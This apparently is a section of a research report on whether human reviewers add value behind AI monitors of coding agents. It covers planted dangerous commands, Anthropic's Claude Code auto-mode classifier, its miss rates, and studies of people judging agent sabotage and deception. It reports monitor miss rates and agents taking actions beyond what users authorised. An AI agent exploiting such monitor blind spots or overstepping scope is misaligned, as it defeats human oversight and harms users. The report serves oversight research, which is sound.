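The house-price experiment tests what an AI adds to people's judgments rather than the reverse. Each of 421 participants guessed the prices of 12 houses and revised the guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. Two of the six facts about each house had meaningless names and altered scales, so that people could make little use of them. One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. Added noise kept the two AIs' accuracy nearly equal, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%,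 but the ACIV of the AI that used all six facts was about 1.8 times as large.

That AI should therefore have helped people more. Overall, it reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests). A clear difference appeared only when the screen highlighted the facts that gave the AI information people lacked. With highlighting, the reductions were 6.94 points for the better-informed AI and 5.31 for the other (p < 0.001). Without it, the other AI helped slightly more. For the better-informed AI, highlighting also reduced error more than a standard explanation (5.88 points, p = 0.002) or no explanation (5.96 points, p = 0.010).

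These p-values are probably too small, because the sample sizes count each person's 12 answers as separate observations. Even if they are correct, they are stronger evidence for the highlighting than for ACIV as a guide to which AI will help. Older data on four other tasks are also mixed. The improvement from AI advice was only 12% to 37% of the ACIV, and performance improved more than twice as much on the task with the smallest ACIV as on one with a larger ACIV. An ACIV measures what an ideal user could gain, and actual users may gain much less.

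### Testing whether the reviewer knows anything extra

An organisation may want to know whether a reviewer adds anything before estimating how much. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a test that requires neither a payoff nor a fitted model. Its null hypothesis is that an expert's prediction is independent of the true outcome once some information X is known. If X is the monitor's output, this hypothesis is true exactly when the reviewer adds nothing in any decision problem.

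The test pairs cases with the same X, then swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair with probability 1/2. Repeating this, say, 1,000 times gives 1,000 shuffled copies of the data. If the expert knows nothing beyond X, the real predictions should do no better than the shuffled ones. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled copies with no more errors than the original data.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, with X as the nine facts about a patient that a standard risk score uses. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, compared with 79% for a rule that admitted patients with scores above 7. A more cautious rule, which admitted everyone with a score above 1, was right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the serious cases, compared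 with 99% for the physicians.

The physicians nevertheless knew something that the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the two decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs, removed errors in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. If the physicians had known nothing extra, the 44 pairs where swapping changed the number of errors should have split about evenly, so the result is very strong evidence that they knew more (p < 0.001). No algorithm that uses only those nine facts could fully reproduce the physicians' knowledge.

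What the test measures depends on the choice of X. If X is everything the monitor could read, and the reviewer reads only the same transcript, the null hypothesis is true however good the reviewer's judgement is, because the verdict depends only on X and chance. A reviewer could read transcripts far better than the monitor and still show no expertise on this test. When the test is used to decide whether to keep a reviewer behind a particular monitor, X should be that monitor's output, a special case that Alur and colleagues mention. This choice also makes pairing easy, since many actions share a suspicion score but hardly any share a transcript.

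A significant result on Alur and colleagues' test doesn't show how much the reviewer's knowledge is worth. They describe the test as a check on a necessary condition for people and AI to do better together. With yes-or-no predictions, the result is the same however misses are weighed against false alarms, so it can't be used to tell whether the knowledge would change a decision under the organisation's own weighting. Finding that out requires an estimate of ACIV or boundary regret.

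We can conclude even less from a non-significant result, because the sample may be too small. The physicians passed easily with 500 pairs, but with only 100 pairs from the same hospital data, the split was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so they would have failed at the usual 5% level.

### Where review logs mislead

If reviewers see the monitor's verdict before giving their own, the estimate of what they add can be too low or too high. Reviewers who defer to the monitor seem to add less than they could, because their verdicts don't show what they would have noticed on their own. Reviewers can also seem to add more than they do if the monitor shows them a score and a written explanation but the log keeps only the flag. Their verdicts then reflect some of the information in the score, which is mistakenly counted as their contribution. The deepfake experiment avoided both problems by recording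 people's answers before they saw the AI's. A pipeline can do the same, and it should log everything the monitor reports.

Blocked actions cause a different problem, because nobody sees what they would have done. In the running example, out of every 100,000 actions, the monitor passes 941 that the reviewer then rejects, and 50 of these are dangerous. At a cost ratio of 10, an analyst who assumes that all 941 were dangerous would credit the reviewer with preventing 9,410 units of harm. In fact, the rejections prevent 500 units of harm and lose 891 units by blocking safe actions. An analyst who drops blocked actions from the data has no rejections left to study. The hospital study largely avoided this problem because a different specialist decided on treatment after admission, and readmissions showed when a discharge had been a mistake. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is to run blocked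 actions in an isolated copy of the system.

Sometimes the decision also changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test of Alur and colleagues to college advisers, who intervene to change how students do. A link between an adviser's action and a student's later results could come from what the adviser knew or from the effect of the intervention. The study therefore treats such a link as necessary but not sufficient for showing that advisers choose the right students to help.

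When people supply the reference labels and harm is rare, even a low error rate can make many of the "dangerous" labels wrong. Suppose experts label 100,000 actions, find all 1,000 dangerous ones, and wrongly call 1% of the harmless ones dangerous. That adds 990 false positives, so nearly half of the actions labelled dangerous are harmless. A reviewer with similar training may make the same mistakes, and the analysis would count this agreement as skill.

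Pooling records from different reviewers can make their decisions look informative when they aren't. Suppose two reviewers reject actions at random, and each handles 10,000 actions that the monitor has passed. One rejects 20% of all actions in a high-risk queue, where 5% are dangerous. The other rejects 1% of all actions in a routine queue, where 0.1% are dangerous. In the combined data, 4.8% of rejected actions are dangerous, compared with 2.3% of approved ones. Giving both models the queue as an input corrects this error.

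Pooling reviewers can also hide value. If one reviewer catches 90% of the monitor's misses and another catches 10%, the average is 50%, but an approval from the first is much better evidence of safety. The second model should therefore include the reviewer's identity as an input, so the organisation needs enough records for each reviewer.

### How many records it takes

The reviewer's catch rate among the monitor's misses is often the most important number and the hardest to measure. If the true rate is q, an estimate from n misses has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For a rate of 50% and a standard error of 5 percentage points, n must be 0.25/0.05² = 100. If 1% of actions are dangerous and the monitor misses 10% of those, one action in 1,000 is a miss. Finding 100 misses then takes about 100,000 actions, each with a verdict and a known true state.

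A sample of 100,000 actions containing about 100 monitor misses gives only a rough estimate of the share that the reviewer catches, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 60%. At a cost ratio of 100, the reviewer's added value of 0.041 per action would have a standard error of about 0.007, because the number of misses the reviewer catches varies by about 7 from one such sample to the next. Cutting the standard error of the catch rate to 2 points would take 625 misses, and so 625,000 actions. Misses are rarer with a better monitor, so if it misses only 2% of dangerous actions, finding 100 misses takes 500,000 actions.

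People at frontier AI companies review far fewer actions than this. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of agent activity a week, all flagged by the company's monitors. At that rate, 100,000 reviews would take 38 years, and because people review only flagged transcripts, the records could never contain a miss.

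### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can create misses instead of waiting for 100 to occur. It writes dangerous actions that the monitor passes, slips them into the reviewers' queue, and counts how many the reviewers reject. It knows the true state of each action because it wrote them. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

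Several groups proposed the same for AI in 2026. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest injecting incorrect actions and intercepting them before they take effect, as one way to check whether approvals are genuine or reflexive. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, recommend planting known failures or replaying past near misses. For past cases, they suggest having someone with ample time establish the right answer, then comparing it with what reviewers catch under a normal workload.

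Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but they know of no published test of the human reviewers behind such monitors. The planted failures that those monitors missed would suit such a test. The next section discusses a paired test of people and AI on dangerous agent commands, which also uses planted cases.

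Planted cases provide only part of the calculation. At a cost ratio of 100, the running example's added value per action is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 100 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.050 − 0.009 = 0.041.

The planted cases measure the reviewer's catch rate among the monitor's misses, which is 0.50. Ordinary records can supply the reviewer's 1% false-alarm rate, but the organisation still has to estimate how often real actions are dangerous and how many of the dangerous ones the monitor misses. If only 0.1% of real actions were dangerous, the first term would fall to 0.005, and blocking the actions that the monitor passes but the reviewer rejects would do more harm than good.

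Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more of the planted threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. But the screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. The planted images were therefore a fair guide to which screeners were better, but overestimated how many real threats they would find.

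One reason is that some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that in about one image in six, the threat was easier to notice because it lay at an unnatural angle to the other items. They estimate that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport they studied would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A clumsy backdoor in otherwise competent code might stand out much more.

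A set of test cases becomes less useful with repeated use. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate for planted images rose over four years, perhaps because screeners improved, came to recognise the images, or both. As scores bunched near the top, screeners became harder to tell apart. The number of images needed per screener for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum, rose from 93 to 189 per half-year.

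The hardest weakness to fix is that planting makes dangerous cases more common, and people find common targets more easily. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes another in which bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare ones but also increased false alarms. Planting can therefore change both the detection rate and the false alarm rate that it is meant to measure.

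In the running example, about one in 900 of the actions that the monitor passes is dangerous. The airport planted threats in about 3% of bags, and planting dangerous actions at that rate here would make them nearly 30 times as common. Planting at the natural rate would avoid this distortion, but collecting 100 cases would then take about 90,000 reviews. The organisation would still not have to establish the true state of every passed action, which may take more work than the reviews. It could also plant cases at two or three different rates and check whether the catch rate falls as they become rarer.

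Planting test cases more often does not help with dangers that nobody has thought of. A catch rate for planted backdoors applies to similar backdoors, but the actions a monitor misses in practice may be different.

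## What did the paired test on dangerous agent commands show?

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic used planted dangerous commands to test both human approvers and the classifier that replaces them. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

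The classifier, the AI monitor here, doesn't see the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so neither a persuasive agent nor instructions hidden in a web page can influence it directly. Anthropic built it in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a command, the classifier rereads the same material and reasons before it decides. In the company's March 2026 tests, the filter alone missed 6.6% of overstepping actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones, while both stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. The two-stage check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

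### The joint table

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110, which completes the table.

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
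|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row matters most for a reviewer who comes after the monitor. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the testers rejected would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

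The testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% therefore overstates what they would add. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. They caught only 5.2% of those, compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. A gap at least this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too. These calculations treat each miss as a separate piece of evidence. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it planted, and if a few of them account for most of the misses, the 5.2% is less certain than the interval suggests.

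The testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed level. But tiredness alone doesn't explain the small gain, because even if testers had caught 17% of the classifier's misses, the combined catch rate would have been only about 91%.

### The missing false alarms

Every planted command was dangerous, so the study measured two catch rates but no false-alarm rates. A Blackwell test needs both kinds of rate. A tester who rejected 13.6% of all commands at random would make the same 143 catches on average, but would provide no information about which commands were dangerous.

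Even without data on harmless commands, we can work out when the classifier would Blackwell-dominate the testers. Their catch rate is 15% of the classifier's, so it dominates them if their false-alarm rate is also at least 15% of its own. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, it dominates unless the testers reject fewer than about one harmless command in 1,600. Even if it dominates, the testers are redundant only if, among the commands it allows, they reject the same share of harmless commands as of dangerous ones, which is 5.2%.

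In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 1,215 access requests, 767 lawful and 448 forbidden. The best model wrongly approved only one forbidden request. A second model placed after it vetoed that request, so it caught all of the first model's misses. Judging the second model by its catches alone would be badly misleading, because it also vetoed 171 lawful requests that the first had approved. Adding it would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval were more than 171 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

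A study can measure how often harmless commands are blocked by planting some that look the same as the dangerous ones. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 coding tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. One safety model blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the twins, so its verdicts gave no information about which commands were harmful. Another system ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed the effects to an AI approver. It blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the twins. Anthropic could have used the same design by showing some testers a harmless twin of the planted command.

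### An illustration with assumed error rates

Without paired false alarms, we have to assume some numbers to find out when a tester's rejection should change the decision. The catch rates below come from the joint table, and the rest are assumptions:

- One command in 1,000 is dangerous.
- The classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless commands, as in Anthropic's March tests.
- The reviewer rejects 3% of harmless commands, whatever the classifier's verdict. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, most of which are probably harmless.

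The table shows the results for a million commands.

| Classifier | Reviewer | Dangerous | Harmless | Harmless per dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocks | rejects | 130 | 120 | 0.9 |
| blocks | approves | 760 | 3,876 | 5.1 |
| allows | rejects | 5.7 | 29,850 | 5,239 |
| allows | approves | 104 | 965,154 | 9,239 |

The last column also gives the cost ratio above which the pipeline should block each group. When the classifier allows a command, the reviewer's verdict can therefore change the best action only at cost ratios between about 5,200 and 9,200. Below that range, the pipeline should allow the command even if the reviewer rejects it, and above it, the pipeline should block everything the agent proposes, even if the reviewer approves. When the classifier blocks a command, the verdict matters only at cost ratios between 0.9 and 5.1. So from about 5 to about 5,200, the pipeline should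 follow the classifier and ignore the reviewer.

A sign-off rule would enforce the reviewer's rejections of commands that the classifier allows. At a cost ratio of 1,000, this would prevent about 5,700 units of harm per million commands but lose 29,850 through needless blocks. Even at the cost ratio most favorable to review, about 9,000, the gain is only 0.02 units per command, so review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than about 2% of a needless block.

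The range depends heavily on the assumptions. If one command in 100 were dangerous, the range would be about 520 to 920. If the reviewer rejected only 1% of harmless commands, the range would start at about 1,750. If the true catch rate among the classifier's misses were 2.4%, the bottom of the confidence interval, the reviewer would reject dangerous commands less often than harmless ones, so a rejection would be weak evidence that the command was safe.

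Where the cost ratio is high enough for this reviewer to matter, a stricter classifier would probably help much more. On the March figures, letting the fast filter decide alone would catch 104 more dangerous commands per million but add about 81,000 needless blocks. That would be worthwhile at any cost ratio above about 780. At 7,000, it would save about 647,000 units, compared with 10,000 from adding the reviewer. These figures are rough because the filter's catch rate comes from just 52 dangerous actions, but the difference is large.

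### What a real user knows

Unlike real users, the testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad command could not have hurt them, and they had no private knowledge of what the user wanted. Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study can't separate consistently good reviewers from lucky ones. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval, but pointed out that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

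The user's private knowledge matters because the classifier's misses in real use often depend on it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined for its March account, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite a project's history. The user knows what they meant, but a hired tester shown a planted command has no such knowledge.

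Users do push back when asked whether a plan fits their aims. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject a harmless plan because it isn't what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve whatever an agent shows them.

Developers describe their own behaviour similarly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% stepped in when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 67% of 107 practitioners said they were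 less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and some respondents also reported paying little attention. In the first, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and in the second, a third said they had become less careful over time.

In tests with ambiguous requests, the classifier performed poorly without knowing what the user knew. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks that deliberately left the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that didn't, so it was slightly more likely to block a permitted action than a forbidden one. Of all the actions that changed anything, 37% were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without consulting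 the classifier.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to find out why such checks fail. It recorded 143 out-of-scope actions by Claude Code and two rival agents. In 132 of them, the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For instance, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying that it may delete only the user's own files. A checker that sees this request has the same evidence whether or not the deletion is permitted, so it cannot tell the two cases apart, however well it reasons.

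Stronger models did not reduce misses for Claude Code's two rivals. Claude Code's own misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and the software treats a refusal as a block. Yang and colleagues got much better results by adding a sentence to each request that stated its scope. Claude Code's checker then missed 8% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67%, and blocked 2% of permitted actions, down from 42%. The sample was small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions from Claude Code, but the other two checkers also improved greatly.

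The user's knowledge can therefore be very valuable, but the user may be able to supply it in a sentence at the start instead of approving commands one at a time. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, and real users may not think of every restriction in advance.

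They may also prefer not to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 that went beyond them. One group could set standing rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

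Yan's experiment also measured false alarms, which Anthropic's did not. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones and 5.9% of the necessary ones. Another group judged only the actions that an AI model had selected for human review, which were all 7 overreaching actions and 3 of the 11 necessary ones. On average, a person in this group approved 2.7 of those 3 necessary actions and 3.2 of the 7 overreaching ones. Compared with blocking everything the model selected, their review helped only if allowing an overreaching action was less harmful than blocking a necessary one. That may sometimes be true, because Yan defined overreach by the assigned task and not by what each person wanted. For example, one of the seven overreaching actions was a call to confirm a flight, which 84% of this group approved.

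### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

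These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 24 in each contained serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions but only 381 manual ones, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the modes were equally safe.

Users also choose the mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each command by hand when working on live infrastructure, and another at the self-driving company Nuro who does so when reviewing other people's code. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more commands that could do serious damage, and these sessions could have a higher harm rate even if the review works well.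 This selection may become stronger because newer versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. The comparison also doesn't show what human review would add after the classifier.

The joint table is consistent with Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Suppose a careful user, familiar with the system, catches half of the dangerous commands the classifier misses and rejects 1% of harmless commands, with the other assumptions unchanged. That user's verdict on a command the classifier allows would matter at cost ratios from about 180 to 17,900, whereas the testers' verdict would matter only from about 5,200 to 9,200.

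## Do people catch the safety errors that AI judges miss?

The test on dangerous commands covered one kind of judgement and one AI monitor. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI models on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items required judging whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task, and others whether a household robot should refuse a request. The 416 participants, recruited online, made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item unaided, another three judged it with one kind of AI help, and another three with a second kind. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the committee's answer.

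Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were therefore right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, whereas the hired testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed. However, Shi and colleagues kept only datasets that were difficult for AI, those on which a screening model scored below 70%. They dropped one about hidden backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8%. In ordinary use, a monitor may make far fewer errors for people to correct.

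### The ceiling and the coin

Someone who always picked the right answer when either Sonnet or the committee had given it would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, the score would be 76.6%. Shi and colleagues treat the gap between the AI's score and this ceiling as the opportunity for people to help. The table gives the scores on the 3,163 items they held back for testing. In the last column, a coin flip replaces the people for four datasets whose questions have two possible answers.

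| Dataset and task | Sonnet | People | Ceiling with people | Ceiling with a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bench: is an AI's message deceptive? | 46.6% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| SHADE-Arena: is an agent's behaviour suspicious? | 68.9% | about 61% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeAgentBench: should a robot refuse a task? | 78.3% | 84.7% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| Attune: which reply did a user prefer? | 53.4% | 46.1% | 70.4% | 76.7% |
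| CulturalBench: cultural knowledge | 72.8% | 71.0% | 83.7% | – |
| FACTS: questions that need a web search | 81.2% | 80.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BBEH-Safety: reasoning puzzles | 49.2% | 39.9% | 60.5% | – |
| Diff-Aware: bias and fairness | 84.5% | 37.9% | 91.4% | – |

The coin has a higher ceiling than the people on three of the four datasets and nearly the same ceiling on the other, even though it carries no information and so has zero added value. When Sonnet is wrong on a two-option question, the coin is right half the time, and a perfect chooser would follow it in exactly those cases. The ceiling is high because the chooser already knows which answer is right.

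The same problem affects comparisons among AI models. If 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) concludes that 15 models collectively know the answers because at least one was right on 98.4% of questions, although the best single model scored 90.5% and a majority vote scored 84.3%.

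For a two-option question, a better test is whether people disagree with the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. On Liar's Bench, people disagreed with Sonnet on 28% of the items it got wrong and 31% of those it got right, so a disagreement by itself was almost no evidence of whether Sonnet was wrong. On the robot tasks, the rates were 46% and 4.5%, so a disagreement was strong evidence that Sonnet was wrong. Yet Sonnet's score is further below the ceiling on Liar's Bench (14.9 points) than on the robot tasks (10.0 points).

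People did catch dangers that Sonnet missed on the robot tasks. Among the tasks that spelled out the robot's actions and the objects involved, people refused 63 that Sonnet would have carried out. Of these, 48 were unsafe and 15 were safe, so blocking all 63 would be worthwhile at any cost ratio above about 0.3. If unsafe tasks were a hundred times rarer relative to safe ones, the same error rates would give 48 unsafe tasks for every 1,500 safe ones, and blocking would be worthwhile only at cost ratios above 31. Only 11 people rated these tasks unaided, so a different group might do noticeably better or worse.

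People mainly corrected false alarms on one part of Liar's Bench, which consists of reports from a trading agent that had received insider tips. They cleared 35 reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and they were right about 31. Clearing all 35 would therefore be worthwhile unless missing a deceptive report was more than about eight times as bad as flagging an honest one. This benefit isn't visible in the Liar's Bench average, which combines these reports with others on which people's disagreement was less useful.

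### Choosing between answers in practice

A working pipeline has to choose between the two answers without knowing which is right. Shi and colleagues tried several rules based on confidence, such as taking the answer given with more confidence, or using people's answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after the test, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone.

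This comparison is demanding because the better source differs between datasets, and an organisation may not know which it is. An organisation that already has a monitor needs to know whether adding people beats the monitor alone. Across all the test items, choosing the more self-consistent source raised accuracy from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9%. Sonnet's self-consistency was how often it repeated its answer when asked five times, and the people's was how many of the three agreed. The gain was statistically significant but less than a tenth of the 12.1 points between Sonnet and the ceiling.

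Confidence rules work badly when the AI is confidently wrong. On 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. The self-consistency rule broke ties in Sonnet's favour, so it discarded all 39 corrections. Using people's judgments for every robot task and Sonnet's for everything else would have gained about 1.0 point overall, slightly more than the confidence rule, though we know this only in hindsight.

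The content of an answer can also show whom to trust. In CulturalBench, each question has several statements to mark true or false. When people disagreed with Sonnet and it had marked more than one statement true, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When they disagreed and Sonnet had marked exactly one true, Sonnet was right 133 times and people 20 times. Following people only in the first case would have added 5.9 points on this dataset, compared with 1.5 for the best confidence rule. But 93% of the questions had exactly one true statement, so telling Sonnet this might have corrected many of the same errors without human review.

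Patterns found in one set of questions may not hold in another. Shi and colleagues used an earlier study to write rules about which questions suit people, then had a language model use those rules to decide who should answer each question. The resulting answers scored on average about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that was not significant.

### Why fact-checking went better

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success with a confidence rule in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they had people and an AI model with a search engine check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model was right on 87.7%, and a majority vote of people was right on 80.6%. The model checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave its most common answer.

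On the 280 sentences where this confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right on 60.5% and people were right on 71.3%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing the results, so the 1.6-point gain may be a little too high, but a range of other thresholds also produced gains.

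The two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest. Across all items, the gain over the AI alone was 1.6 points in the DeepMind study and 0.9 in the later study by Shi and colleagues. The accuracy gap between people and AI can't explain the larger gain in the DeepMind study, because people were 7 points behind the AI there and only 2 to 3 points behind Sonnet in the later study.

The type of task explains more. On the web-search questions in the later study, the best confidence rule raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%, a larger gain than DeepMind's. With Gemini, which already scored 89.2%, the gain was only 0.4 points. A person can often look up a fact that a model is unsure of, but there may be no equivalent source for checking whether an agent is being deceptive.

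The AI's confidence also has to be lower when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested similar rules on knowledge, reading, reasoning and deception tasks. On the three deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across all test items, the best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably.

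People may do worse than a model even when the model is rightly unsure. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model was right on 37.7% of the items where it was least confident, and unaided people were right on 28.4% of them. Those items included graduate-level science questions, and the participants were not experts. The DeepMind rule succeeded because the AI was often wrong about the sentences where it had low confidence, and people were better at checking those sentences.

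### How AI help makes mistakes overlap

Shi and colleagues also tested two ways of helping people. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, moving from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and to 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people became much less likely to correct the AI:

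| | People right when the AI is wrong | People wrong when the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% |
| With Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 10.9% |

With help, people's answers matched the AI's more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their judgements were less independent, so they more often repeated information the pipeline already had from the AI. An audit that tracked only people's accuracy would not detect this change.

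Blackwell's test can show whether people lost information as well as independence. Suppose for simplicity that every question has two possible answers. Disagreeing with the AI then works like a flag, whose catch rate for AI errors is in the table's left column and whose false-alarm rate is in the right column. By this test, the disagreements of people who had Sonnet's candidate answers are a garbling of those of unaided people. Software could reproduce the aided group's error rates by keeping a random 41% of the unaided committees' disagreements with Sonnet and adding disagreements on 9% of the items where those committees had agreed with it.

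The result for Gemini's smaller questions is less clear. With these questions, people disagreed with Gemini less often, but they were 2.0 times as likely to disagree when it was wrong as when it was right, compared with 1.6 times for unaided people. A disagreement was therefore stronger evidence of an error, but people caught fewer errors, so neither signal dominates the other. This calculation is rough because some questions had more than two possible answers.

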